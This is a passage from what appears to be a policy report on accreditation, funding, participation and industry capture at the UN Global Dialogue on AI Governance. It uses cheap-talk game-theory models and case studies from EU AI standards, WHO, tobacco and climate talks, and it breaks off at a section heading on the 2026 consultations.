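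The ECOSOC committee can keep an organisation out without refusing it. When a member asks another question, the application normally moves to the next session, and the committee holds only two sessions a year. The International Dalit Solidarity Network, which campaigns against caste discrimination, waited about 15 years and received around 100 written questions. During that time, it had no final refusal to challenge. The Council bypassed the committee and granted the network status in December 2022.

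ECOSOC's 1996 resolution on NGOs sets out a fairer procedure for UN conferences. If the secretariat does not recommend an applicant, it has to give its reasons and let the applicant respond. If governments then fail to decide within 24 hours of taking up the recommendations, the applicant receives interim accreditation. Governments therefore can't keep an applicant out simply by delaying, as they can in the NGO committee.

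### Registration and the choice of speakers in Geneva

To register for Geneva, every participant uploaded a passport or identity card, and governments also sent a diplomatic note listing their delegations. The United Nations registration page does not list grounds for refusal, promise to give reasons or describe an appeal procedure. The organisers decided on each request themselves, so no single government could veto an applicant, but applicants depended on the organisers' discretion.

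The bar on people without an organisation makes it easier to check identities and limit numbers, and it gives other participants some idea of whom a speaker represents. It also shuts out independent researchers, former employees of AI companies who speak only for themselves, and community leaders whose groups have no legal registration. Individuals could still take part in the consultation by sending written submissions.

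Registration closed on 25 June, according to *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* (2026), a notice from CADE, a project that supports civil society in digital policy. That was 11 days before the meeting, but consulates of Schengen countries, including Switzerland, normally have 15 days to decide on a short-stay visa. Anyone who needed a visa and waited until the deadline to register was probably too late, even if the organisers approved them the same day.

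Admission did not guarantee a chance to speak. People who wanted to speak from the floor had to sign up in advance. The United Nations also invited expressions of interest in co-chairing a thematic discussion, due by 28 May. For this role, stakeholders had to nominate a "senior representative or equivalent", and states had to nominate someone at a high political level. Seniority helps to attract ministers and chief executives, but it is a poor test of whether someone knows how AI affects a hospital or a farming community.

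Applicants found the process hard to follow. At a civil society meeting the day after the Dialogue, participants asked how the organisers had selected contributors, and several organisations said they had had no chance to engage, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Report on Designing AI Governance* (2026). The report adds that the five coalitions later asked the secretariat to confirm speakers as soon as it lists them and to announce panel changes at least two weeks ahead.

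### How many people came

Published attendance figures for Geneva range from 2,200 to more than 4,200, largely because some count registrations. Co-chair Rein Tammsaar of Estonia gave the highest figure in the closing session, "more than 4,200 registered participants" from 1,800 entities, according to the automatic transcript (United Nations, *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*). The EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) repeated the number without the word "registered" in *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), as did the post on EJIL: Talk!.

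The official figure given since the meeting is lower, at more than 3,000. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports the same number from the co-chairs' summary. The United Nations does not define the figure, but it is probably the number of people who attended. If so, slightly more than 70% of those who registered came.

The figure of 2,200 is probably a mistake. The Global Network Initiative attributes it to Tammsaar, speaking on 8 July, along with a count of 1,800 entities. Two days earlier, he had told reporters that there were more than 4,000 participants from 1,800 entities, according to the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The number of entities stayed the same while the number of people fell by almost half, so the speaker or the note-taker most likely made an error.

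Country totals also differ, perhaps for the same reason. Tammsaar's closing figure of nearly 170 member states came with the registration numbers, while the official total of 163 counts delegations. By the official count, about 30 of the UN's 193 members sent no delegation.

### Missing groups and the position of the United States

Tammsaar acknowledged in Geneva that some countries were still missing. His co-chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, named Indigenous peoples, environmental groups and women's groups among those absent. The Global Network Initiative reports that she attributed this partly to language barriers and said the regional consultations had been especially effective for that reason. The five coalitions also found women and Indigenous peoples under-represented. Other participants at the 8 July meeting added marginalised communities and the people whose data AI systems use.

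Members of some of these groups may have attended in another capacity. A woman who works for a technology company, for example, counts towards attendance by women but does not represent a women's organisation. To know whether a group is missing, organisers need to record whom participants represent as well as personal characteristics such as gender.

Several accounts describe the United States as absent, which is true of the launch but not of the Geneva meeting. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, a commentary from the think tank CSIS, notes that the US government missed the launch in September 2025, although Microsoft and Meta joined. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) describes the US as absent from Geneva and also as "outside of or peripheral to" the Dialogue.

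The second description is more accurate. According to the United Nations transcript, Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke for the United States in the government plenary on 7 July. Tanner and colleagues call this working-level participation. Many other countries sent ministers to the same session. Strickland described voluntary cooperation between government and industry as the only approach to AI security agile enough to keep up, and presented the spread of American AI as an opportunity for bilateral diplomacy.

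The United States therefore attended but gave the forum little political support. Admission rules cannot change that, because every member state already has a seat and decides whom to send. American companies cannot substitute for that support, because they have no authority to commit their government to common understandings.

### The cost of taking part

In paragraph 11 of the resolution, the General Assembly provided for voluntary contributions towards participation and required the UN to make those contributions public. The United Nations lists four contributors for Geneva: the ASEAN Foundation, the Slovak foreign ministry and two German political foundations, the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung and the Heinrich Böll Foundation. Their money and in-kind support went to participants from developing countries, whom the joint secretariat selected after a global call.

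The Böll foundation's fellowship, for example, paid for international travel, local transport and up to three nights in Geneva for civil society experts from the Global South, according to CADE's *Heinrich Böll Foundation launches fellowship for Global South voices in AI governance* (2026). Fellows also got help with registration and accreditation. Three nights are enough for a two-day meeting but not for the rest of that week, when the AI for Good summit and the WSIS Forum ran until 10 July and much of the informal discussion took place.

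Holding the three events together let well-funded participants attend all of them on one air ticket. But AI for Good began on the Dialogue's second day, in the same building but with separate registration, and the WSIS Forum overlapped with both days. A company could send a person to each event, while a two-person NGO or diplomatic mission had to choose which to attend. Participants on 8 July complained that clashing meetings made it hard to follow the discussions that mattered to them. The New York session will be held back-to-back with a UN forum on science and technology, which will again save on fares but could cause the same conflict if the programmes overlap.

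Visas may be a larger obstacle in New York. The five coalitions have asked the secretariat for logistical help with visas, especially for participants from the Global South. Under its 1947 agreement with the UN, the United States must not impede travel to the headquarters by certain groups, including representatives of NGOs with consultative status and other people the UN invites on official business. A university or community group without that status therefore needs a formal invitation, and an automatic registration receipt may not be enough. Even applicants with an invitation have to get a consular appointment in time.

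*We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026) proposes a dedicated trust fund, similar to that of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), to pay for governments, researchers and civil society groups with less money. Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, wrote the article with Costa Rica's science minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora.

The IPCC's fund also depends on voluntary contributions, so a similar fund for the Global Dialogue would not guarantee an income. Its main advantage would be that organisers could carry money over from earlier years and promise support before they know what this year's donors will give, so applicants could arrange visas sooner. The IPCC mainly uses its fund for scientists and government delegates from developing countries and economies in transition. The Global Dialogue's fund would need written rules reserving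 a share for civil society, or governments could use up the money on their own delegations.

The sums need not be large. If the fund brought one official and two stakeholders from each of 50 countries, at $4,000 a person, it would spend $600,000 a meeting before administration. Interpretation, disability access and childcare would cost extra, but without them some of the funded participants could not take a full part.

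Online access costs less than attending in person and reaches more people. The coalitions asked for regional and online consultations to continue, and for people who cannot attend or do not get to speak to have another way to contribute. Remote participants miss the corridor conversations where delegations often test wording, so online access is a poor reason to cut the travel budget.

### An admission procedure

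The co-chairs could combine Geneva's registration system with the safeguards in ECOSOC's conference rules. For New York, the procedure might run as follows:

1. By 8 February 2027, 12 weeks before the meeting, the secretariat publishes the criteria and opens one form for registration, travel support and speaking requests. The criteria cover identity, relevance to the mandate and security. Consultative status counts as proof of identity but is not a requirement.
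2. People without an organisation may apply with references from two admitted organisations, or from a community they can show they represent.
3. The secretariat decides within ten working days. It sends successful applicants a formal invitation for their visa application and gives the others written reasons.
4. Any government may object within the same ten days. The secretariat publishes the objection, the government's name and its reasons, and the applicant has five days to reply.
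5. The co-chairs decide on objections. Applicants stay on the list until they do, unless there is specific evidence of a security threat.
6. A refused applicant may appeal to three people who had no part in the first decision, one each from a government, a stakeholder group and the secretariat. They answer within five working days.
7. If there are more suitable applicants than places, each constituency chooses its own representatives under rules it has published. Organisers reserve travel money for the groups that were missing in Geneva.

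Some governments will dislike having to object in public, and a few might demand a veto before they agree to anything else. The co-chairs could then offer a vote of all member states on contested names, with a majority needed to exclude someone. A government with a strong case could still get a person excluded, but it would have to persuade others. The procedure does not limit how many people a company may send, which is a separate question about capture by companies.

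After the meeting, the secretariat should publish how many people applied, were approved, obtained a visa and attended, by country and type of organisation. The stage at which people drop out suggests why. If 80% of approved applicants from rich countries attend but only 50% of those from poor countries do, the obstacle is probably money or visas, and looser registration criteria would not help. If approval rates are low for groups that criticise a particular government, the organisers should look for political pressure, even if no government has objected openly.

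Other signs appear before the meeting starts. Applications still "under review" after the last practical date for getting a visa have in effect been refused. A rise in objections without reasons means governments are treating the procedure as a veto. If the travel fund mostly supports people who also came to Geneva, it is probably reaching those who already know how to apply. If the new co-chairs again have to name Indigenous peoples, environmental groups and women's groups as missing in May, the organisers will have known about the gap for ten months.

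## Limiting capture by interested parties

Most organisations that apply to attend an AI dialogue want something from the outcome, but that is no reason to exclude them. A developer can explain what a reporting rule would cost, and a trade union can describe what happens in workplaces without one. The danger is that one participant gains so much control over the agenda, the evidence or who attends that governments stop weighing its interests against those of others.

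### Capture and ordinary lobbying

Capture means steering a public process towards a participant's interest and away from the purpose governments created it for. It differs from lobbying, which means trying to persuade the people who decide. A company that asks diplomats for a weaker rule, even every day, is lobbying as long as the diplomats know who is asking and hear from others before they decide.

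To show capture, a critic has to identify the purpose of the process, a result that departs from that purpose in a participant's favour, and the influence that caused the departure. The UN General Assembly stated the Global Dialogue's purpose in paragraph 4 as helping AI contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals and closing digital divides between and within countries. A cloud company that campaigns for wider access to computing power serves both its own interests and that purpose, so its self-interest alone does not show capture.

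The last part of the test is hard, as a complaint about the Geneva agenda shows. Aneja and Gupta criticise the Dialogue for assuming that more access to AI is desirable in itself, and for placing opportunities and capacity ahead of safety and human rights. Companies that sell AI benefit from those priorities. But governments themselves made capacity-building their first priority before the meeting, which is enough to explain the agenda. To establish capture, a critic would have to show that companies shaped what those governments wanted.

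In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often acquire regulation and have it designed for their own benefit. Early work on capture in AI policy relied on expert opinion. For a 2024 paper, Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts, and 15 named agenda-setting as a way for companies to capture policy. Disputes over European AI standards have since provided cases that outsiders can examine.

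### How participants steer a process

Whoever writes the first draft has an advantage over those who comment on it. *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, describes this advantage in JTC 21, the committee that writes technical standards for the EU's AI Act. Work often begins with an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy can submit it as a starting text, and will have less to change later if the committee keeps most of it.

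An existing international standard can have the same effect. According to an anonymous member of the committee, large technology companies pushed the committee to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation that a Microsoft employee had edited. That standard treats risk as risk to the organisation, while the AI Act addresses risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The dispute delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year. The European Commission later ruled the international standard unsuitable for that part of the Act.

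The number of people who support a position matters even when nobody votes, because a chair looking for consensus notices how many agree. A multinational can join the national standards body of every country where it has a branch. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about a meeting where people from seven countries supported the same view, and it then became clear that "they all have the same line manager". Companies can also pay consultants, who do not have to name their clients publicly. The Global Dialogue has a similar weakness, since a company, its trade association and a research institute it funds can all register separately. The official count of more than 1,000 stakeholder entities in Geneva therefore does not measure how many independent interests were present.

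Sponsorship brings contact and goodwill. Microsoft and the Irish standards body hosted a JTC 21 plenary at Microsoft's Dublin office in February 2024, and Amazon sponsored the one in Turin that November. Both events made a host of a company with a direct interest in the text, though neither shows that a sponsor changed a standard.

People who change jobs or hold two roles at once can bring the interests of one role into the other. Microsoft employees regularly lead at least three national delegations to JTC 21. They have to present the position their national committee agreed, but they choose when to ask a question and how firmly to defend a point. The European Ombudsman's *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026) covers a complaint by four civil society organisations, which alleged a conflict of interest in the appointment to a more senior post, the Commission's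 Special Envoy for Industrial AI. A person from industry may be the best qualified, so it is sensible to specify which decisions that person should stay out of.

Governments can capture a forum too. They can exclude critics, as Russia did in the UN's cyber working group, or send organisations that they control to speak as civil society. In 2025, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists reported that it had examined 106 NGOs from mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan with UN consultative status and found that 59 had close ties to the Chinese government or Communist Party. A diplomat who hears five of these groups praise a policy may wrongly assume that they formed their views independently, although such ties do not prove that the government dictates every statement. ECOSOC requires NGOs with consultative status to declare government funding openly, but the Global Dialogue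 has no such rule for the groups it admits.

Advocacy groups have interests too, even when they seek no profit. The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, in their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), ask governments to end corporate impunity and invest in public computing power. They make these demands in their own names, which is ordinary lobbying. It would be closer to capture if a dozen groups with the same funder appeared to reach the same view independently. Aneja and Gupta note that civil society sent more written submissions before Geneva than any other stakeholder group. If co-chairs treated each submission as a vote, they would reward whichever coalition persuaded the most members to send similar letters.

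Foundations can also fund staff inside government. In 2023, Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, with funding from the foundation Open Philanthropy, was paying fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. The fellows gave short-staffed offices expertise they lacked, but critics worried that the arrangement also favoured the foundation's view of AI risk. A rule that covered only companies would not apply to such funding.

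### What a biased adviser can convey

Control of information is harder to see than sponsorship or a large delegation. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard model, in which one adviser knows the truth and one decider does not. The adviser faces no direct penalty for lying, and the decider cannot verify what the adviser says.

Suppose diplomats want to know how many months developers need before a reporting rule takes effect. The right answer lies between 0 and 20 months, and the diplomats consider every value equally likely. A company knows the answer but wants a longer delay. On a scale where 20 months equals 1, let *t* be the right answer, *y* the delay the diplomats choose, and *b* the extra time the company wants. The diplomats lose (*y* − *t*)² and the company loses (*y* − *t* − *b*)², so large errors hurt much more than small ones. Both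 sides know *b*.

The company cannot credibly give an exact figure. If the diplomats believed exact figures, the company would add the extra time it wants to the true figure, and they would stop believing it. It can still make a vaguer claim, such as "less than three months", because a company that needs longer would not want the diplomats to act on that claim. Crawford and Sobel proved that an adviser in this model in effect reveals only which of several ranges contains the truth.

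The size of the ranges follows from the company's incentives. The diplomats respond to each range by choosing its midpoint. If the truth lies exactly on the border between two ranges, the company must be equally happy with either midpoint, or it would shift the border. Working this out makes each range 4*b* longer than the one below it. With *N* ranges, the first of length *L*, the total is

*NL* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* = 1.

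Because *L* must be positive, the advice can separate at most *N* ranges, where *N* is the largest whole number for which 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1.

If the company wants one extra month (*b* = 0.05), it can convey which of three ranges the answer falls in: below 2.7 months, from 2.7 to 9.3, or above 9.3. The top range is the widest because a company would claim to need a long time anyway. If it wants four extra months (*b* = 0.2), it can convey only whether the answer is below or above two months. If it wants five or more (*b* ≥ 0.25), its advice conveys no information, even though it knows the exact answer.

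The diplomats in this model know the company's bias and allow for it, so they are never misled on average, but the bias still leaves them with less detailed information. Biased advice can therefore harm a forum even without capture in the popular sense, where officials believe a misleading claim.

### When handing over the decision works better

Diplomats who cannot get a precise answer could let the company choose the date. The company would choose the right date plus its extra time, *b*, so the diplomats' average loss would be *b*². If they consult the company but keep the decision, their average loss is 1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3. Without any advice, they would choose the middle of the scale and lose 1/12, or about 0.083, on average.

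| Extra time the company wants | *b* | Ranges it can convey | Loss if diplomats consult | Loss if the company decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 4 months | 0.20 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 5 months | 0.25 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.063 |
| 6 months | 0.30 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.090 |

With a bias of one month, the typical error is about two and a half months if the diplomats consult the company and one month if they hand over the decision. Handing over remains better until the company wants about 5.8 extra months, so keeping control is not always safer. At five months the company's advice is useless, but the diplomats would still do better to let it decide, because its knowledge reduces the error by more than its bias adds.

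*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows that a decision-maker prefers to delegate to a better-informed agent as long as their interests don't differ too much relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty. It also shows that keeping a veto usually leaves the decision-maker worse off, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. An agent facing a veto has a reason to propose what will pass, even if the evidence supports something else.

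That finding counts against having a mixed group draft a test method and governments decide afterwards whether to use it. The loss of accuracy is probably worth accepting, since governments answer for the result and care about more than accuracy. They can reduce the loss by agreeing in advance to accept any draft that meets written conditions, and keeping a veto only over drafts that do not. Governments have to reach the common understandings themselves, so they cannot delegate that work.

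In the model, a diplomat who simply trusted the company's advice would choose the company's preferred date. That would be a small mistake if the company's hidden bias were one month, but if it were six months, the diplomat would do better to ignore the advice. Disclosure is therefore most valuable when a participant's interest is both large and hard to see, as when a consultant speaks for an unnamed client.

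### Hearing advisers who want different things

Adding advisers does not necessarily help. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) considers a decision-maker who hears from two fully informed advisers in turn. In this model, if both advisers want to push the decision in the same direction, the decision-maker gains nothing by adding the more biased one.

In an example from an earlier version by Krishna and Morgan (1999), one adviser has a bias of 1/40, or half a month on the 20-month scale, and the other has a bias of 1/9, or just over two months. Consulting only the less biased adviser leaves a loss of 0.0083. If each knows that the other is speaking, and both influence the outcome, the smallest possible loss is 0.0247. A panel of three companies that want the same delay may therefore teach diplomats less than one carefully chosen company.

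Advisers with opposed biases are more useful. Suppose a campaign group wants the rule six months too early and a company wants it six months too late. Neither could convey anything to the diplomats alone. When the diplomats consult both, the group names a date first, and the company then agrees or objects. The diplomats accept an objection only if the company asks for at least 12 more months.

If the group tells the truth, the company gains nothing by objecting, because the objection would lead to a date 12 months too late, which is as far from the company's ideal as the true date. If the group names too early a date, the company objects and wins a much later one, which the group likes even less than the true date. So the group tells the truth whenever the answer is below eight months. Above that, a 12-month objection would go past the end of the scale, so the company can no longer threaten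 one, and the diplomats learn only that the answer is more than eight months. Their average loss still falls from 0.083 to 0.018.

Consulting opposed advisers doesn't help if their biases are too large. If each adviser wanted to move the date by ten months or more, half the scale, neither would reveal anything, whether consulted alone or together. A plenary might enjoy a debate between a company that rejects every rule and a group that wants to ban the technology, but learn nothing from it. Organisers should choose speakers who disagree but can imagine evidence that would change their recommendation.

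### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that diplomats know how biased each adviser is, but real delegations often have to guess, particularly when the adviser is a consultant or a think tank. Delegations also meet the same organisations year after year, so a company that exaggerates at one meeting may find fewer people willing to listen at the next. Concern for its reputation could make its advice more precise than the model predicts.

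Like Aghion and Tirole's model of advice, this model assumes a single decision-maker. An intergovernmental dialogue has several, and a company that looks moderately biased to one ministry may look extreme to another. The model also reduces the decision to a single number and, unlike Aghion and Tirole's, assumes that the adviser acquires its knowledge without effort.

The largest omission is evidence that others can check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a separate line of theory, which assumes that people can withhold information but cannot lie about it, so the decider can learn from their silence. If diplomats know that a company ran a safety test but won't share the result, they can reasonably suspect that it was bad. Organisers can change how much they learn by changing what they ask for, since a log of past incidents can be evidence, while advice about the right date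 for a rule is mostly opinion.

### Who sits on Europe's AI standards committee

The best-documented dispute over industry's influence concerns JTC 21. Its standards matter because, once the Commission cites them in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow them are presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the AI Act. The committee does not publish its members' employers.

Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public pages and found 143 people identified, by themselves or others, as members of the committee. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society. The Commission told the Observatory that more than 200 experts were involved, so the count covers at most about 70% of the committee, and it includes only people whose membership was mentioned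 online.

In January 2025 the Commission acknowledged to Corporate Europe Observatory that industry still made up the majority. But in February 2026 it told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it had no official statistics, and pointed to a questionnaire that one of the committee's task groups had launched in March 2025. By that measure, civil society groups, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

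The two counts may conflict less than they appear to. Companies account for only 38% of the 143 people, and counting consultancies as industry raises its share above half. If some consultants described themselves as independent in the questionnaire, both counts could fit much the same committee. The central question is whom the consultants represent, which can't be determined from either count because consultants don't have to disclose their clients.

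Seat counts are also an imprecise measure of influence. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry held more than half the places on the French, British and Dutch national committees. But an officer on one national committee said about 20 people follow the work and at most five write the text. Groups representing smaller interests also hold some important positions. Small Business Standards leads the working group on risk and quality management, and the European trade union confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness.

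Participants also differ in funding. The EU gives a total of about €4.2 million a year to the four organisations that represent small firms, consumers, environmental interests and workers, for standards work of all kinds. None of the four has a vote in the committee. They told the Commission that long procedures and the cost of taking part still limit what they can do.

The Commission defends industry's central role by arguing that standards need people with detailed technical knowledge and that companies are the main users of the standards. That is a good reason for companies to attend in large numbers, but a weaker one for letting their employees hide whom they work for, since disclosing an engineer's employer doesn't make the engineer's knowledge less useful.

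Large companies had the opportunity to steer the committee, and the fight over ISO/IEC 42001 suggests that some tried. The evidence does not show that they succeeded there, because other experts objected and the Commission rejected the standard. Some of the people Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed suspected that delay was the aim. No document confirms this, and a disagreement over a difficult text can last a year without anyone planning it.

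Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. In her decision of 25 November 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Ombudsman found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews their work before approval. She also suggested ways to increase transparency and repeated them publicly two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The case took 16 months, more than twice as long as the Global Dialogue's co-chairs have to prepare for New York, so the Dialogue cannot rely on later complaints as a substitute for advance disclosure.

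The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* summarises academics' recommendation to divide the work between standards bodies and the Commission. Standards bodies would continue to write some standards at the Commission's request, but for technologies such as AI, the Commission could issue specifications itself after open public deliberation. This would suit questions that engineering knowledge alone cannot settle, such as how much bias is acceptable in a hiring system.

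### Lobbying records and summit invitations

Lobbying disclosures show how quickly companies' interest in AI policy has grown. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on lobbying the US federal government in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023. Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000 over the same period. These figures don't show which of the companies' requests succeeded. The General Assembly created no similar register for the Global Dialogue.

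For summits, outsiders usually have only a guest list, such as the names of the six companies that France invited to the G7 meeting. The chairs of the EU's code of practice also held workshops with model developers that other stakeholders could not attend. These examples show that companies had access, but not whether they influenced the outcome. To judge that, a researcher would need the draft from before the meeting, the companies' requests and the final text, but hosts rarely publish the draft or the requests.

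### Comparing the remedies

Forums use six main remedies against capture. They differ in which routes they close and in how much useful information they sacrifice.

| Remedy | What it limits | How a participant can get round it | Effect on useful information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of interests | Hidden employers, clients and funders | Vague declarations that nobody checks | Keeps it and helps others judge it |
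| Caps on seats and speakers | Weight of numbers | Subsidiaries, consultants and funded groups | Keeps it if written evidence has no cap |
| Separate constituencies | One interest speaking for another | Front groups that join the wrong constituency | Keeps it and brings out disagreement |
| Recusal | Decisions on one's own interest | A narrow definition of "interest" | Keeps it if the person gives evidence first |
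| Public funding records | Hidden sponsorship | Payments through intermediaries | Little effect |
| Exclusion | Direct participation | Allied groups and government badges | Loses it unless a law requires disclosure |

The effect of an attendance cap depends on how it defines an organisation. Suppose 20 people attend a session and seven of them work for branches or consultants of the same company, giving it 35% of the room. A cap of two people per registered organisation changes nothing if the seven registered through seven bodies. A cap of two per corporate group, including paid consultants, cuts the company's share to two of 15, or 13%. The organisers can apply the second cap only if they know who employs and pays each participant, so participants have to disclose this first.

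### The Scientific Panel's rules

The General Assembly set stricter rules for the Scientific Panel than for the Dialogue, where the Panel presents its report. Under paragraph 2 of the resolution, Panel candidates must disclose all conflicts of interest, including financial, professional and personal ones, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. No more than two of the 40 members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees are not eligible.

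The cap prevents any company or country from holding more than 5% of the seats, but company employees may still serve, and the cap does not cover two laboratories with the same funder. The resolution does not require the UN to publish the disclosures, and it sets no rule for when a member must withdraw from drafting. A member who advises a chip maker could therefore declare the connection and still write the passage on computing power, unless the Panel's own procedures prevent it.

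None of these rules applies to the stakeholders who co-chair thematic discussions. Extending the disclosure rule to them would add little work, since each meeting has only a few of them. A complete ban on interested co-chairs would be harder to defend, because nearly everyone with relevant experience works for an organisation that has a position.

### Lessons from health, tobacco and climate talks

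The World Health Organization (WHO) has the most detailed general rules. Its Framework of Engagement with Non-State Actors, which member states adopted in 2016, divides outside organisations into NGOs, private sector entities, philanthropic foundations and academic institutions. Business associations count as private sector even if they are non-profit, and so do NGOs that companies influence strongly enough. The WHO assesses the risks before it works with outside organisations, and keeps a public register with information on their governance and funding. It does not accept staff on secondment from companies.

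Classifying groups by who controls them would solve part of the problem in AI forums, where a trade association and a research institute may depend on the same company. The WHO has permanent staff for this work, but the Global Dialogue has to find support within existing UN resources. A small secretariat could start with co-chairs, panel speakers and sponsors, and leave audience members until later.

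The WHO refuses to engage with the tobacco industry, and Article 5.3 of its Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, in force since 2005, also requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial and other vested interests. In their 2008 guidelines, the parties to the convention justified this requirement by saying that the industry's interests conflict fundamentally and irreconcilably with public health. They advise governments to meet the industry only when regulation strictly requires it, to make those meetings transparent, and to treat state-owned tobacco companies like private ones.

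The reason for excluding tobacco companies from tobacco policy does not apply to AI developers in the same way, although some campaigners want a similar exclusion. Cigarettes harm people who use them as intended, and the tobacco treaty aims to reduce their use. The Global Dialogue has a mandate to spread the benefits of AI as well as to discuss its risks, so developers' interests conflict with that mandate on some questions and fit it on others. Excluding developers from everything would also remove the organisations that governments expect to provide computing power and training.

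A narrower version makes sense. Where developers' interest directly opposes the public's, as it does on penalties for hiding an incident, they should give evidence but not help draft the conclusion. The rule on state-owned companies also carries over well. A developer that a government owns or directs should face the same limits as a private one, even if its staff attend as diplomats.

The UN climate talks illustrate the uses and limits of disclosure. The UN climate secretariat began requiring more information about participants' affiliations for the 2023 conference. For the 2025 conference in Belém, it also asked non-government participants to disclose who was paying for them to attend, but this requirement did not cover people on government badges.

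The campaign coalition Kick Big Polluters Out uses the participant lists to count fossil fuel lobbyists. It counted 2,456 in 2023, 1,773 in 2024 and about 1,600 in 2025. The conferences also became smaller, so the fall does not show that disclosure drove lobbyists away. By the coalition's definition, about one participant in 25 was a lobbyist in 2025, a larger share than the year before. Disclosure made the count possible and gave critics evidence, but it gave no one the power to reduce the number of lobbyists. Lobbyists could also avoid disclosure by attending on government badges, which were exempt.

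### Keeping information that only companies have

AI companies have a serious objection to all of these restrictions. They know things nobody else does, such as how an unreleased model behaved in tests, which safeguards users have broken, and what a particular check costs to run. A forum that limits their involvement may write rules nobody can follow, or overlook a danger only the developers have seen.

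A company's knowledge gives it a claim to be heard, but it can be heard without helping to choose the agenda or approve the text. That knowledge also gives governments a reason to ask the company for evidence. A statement that a test would be "impractical" is cheap talk of the kind that Crawford and Sobel studied, but others may be able to check a record of how many hours the company's last three tests took.

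The co-chairs could therefore send companies specific written questions before a session and publish which companies answered. If five developers report how often outsiders bypassed a safeguard and a sixth declines, delegations will suspect that the sixth is hiding a poor result. They should allow for innocent explanations, since the company may not collect the figure or may have promised a customer to keep it confidential. Details that would help an attacker should go to a small group of independent experts, who can tell governments whether the evidence supports the company's claims.

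The tobacco treaty's guidelines, which keep the industry out of policymaking, also advise governments to require regular information from it on production, marketing and lobbying. Governments can do this because the companies are subject to national law. The Global Dialogue cannot compel anyone to answer, so if it excluded companies, it would lose information that governments can still require from the tobacco industry. For a voluntary forum, better tools than exclusion are disclosure, separate constituencies, recusal after giving evidence, and caps that leave written evidence unlimited.

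Organisers should also fund participants who can contradict the companies. Hearing from opposed advisers has no benefit if one side cannot afford to attend or does not understand the subject well enough to object. A researcher who can spot an unrealistic cost estimate makes a company's testimony more useful, because the company knows the researcher may challenge it.

### Rules for the New York meeting

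The secretariat could publish a one-page declaration for every stakeholder co-chair, panel speaker and sponsor by 19 April 2027, two weeks before the New York meeting. It would list the person's employer, any client with an interest in the session, whoever is paying for the trip, and every source that provides more than 10% of the organisation's income. Organisations would also declare government funding and control. Companies, universities and campaign groups should all use the same form, because a hidden funder creates the same problem in each.

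Organisations under common control, together with their paid consultants, would share at most two speaking places across the two days. When a session covers a contested question, the organisers would invite people with opposed interests and let each respond to the other. A co-chair whose organisation stands to gain or lose directly from the answer would hand over the chair for that item but could still give evidence.

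The secretariat should apply the existing rule on publishing voluntary contributions to cash and also to free venues, receptions and seconded staff, and state what each contribution was used for. If companies pay into a common pool, they can fund travel for participants from developing countries without choosing who goes.

Full publication of funding sources could endanger some groups. An organisation that criticises its own government may be prosecuted for accepting foreign money, and a public list of its donors would help the prosecutor. Such a group should be able to name its donors to the secretariat in confidence, with a public note that it has done so. The exception should require evidence of risk, since companies and government-backed groups would otherwise claim it too.

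The secretariat does not have the staff to audit every declaration, but it can check a random tenth of them and any that another participant challenges with evidence. A person who hid a client or funder would lose their speaking place. Their organisation could not nominate speakers or co-chairs for the following year's meeting, but it could still send written evidence under its own name.

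## Running a consultation whose effect can be traced

Organisers who know whose interests an adviser serves still have to collect the advice and show what they did with it. They usually do this through a consultation, in which the people responsible for a decision invite comments before making it. A consultation's effect is traceable if an outsider can follow a proposal from the original submission to the sentence it changed, or to the organisers' reason for rejecting it.

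### Seven steps and how they go wrong

| Step | How it fails | What an outsider would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the decision that the consultation should inform | Organisers have already taken it, or describe it too vaguely | Nobody can name a choice that is still open |
| Ask questions people can answer | Broad questions attract general position papers | Readers cannot compare two answers to the same question |
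| Allow enough time and languages | Only organisations with policy staff reply | Submissions come from a few capitals, many on the last day |
| Publish the submissions | Files appear late, or nobody can search them | Outsiders cannot check the organisers' totals |
| Group them into distinct proposals | Staff fold specific requests into themes such as "human rights" | Authors cannot find their own proposal in the list |
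| Answer each proposal in a response table | Staff write "noted" or reuse one reason | Refusals read alike, whatever people asked for |
| Show the changes in the next draft | Drafters issue a clean text | Nobody can match an "adopted" proposal to a sentence |

### The 2026 consultations

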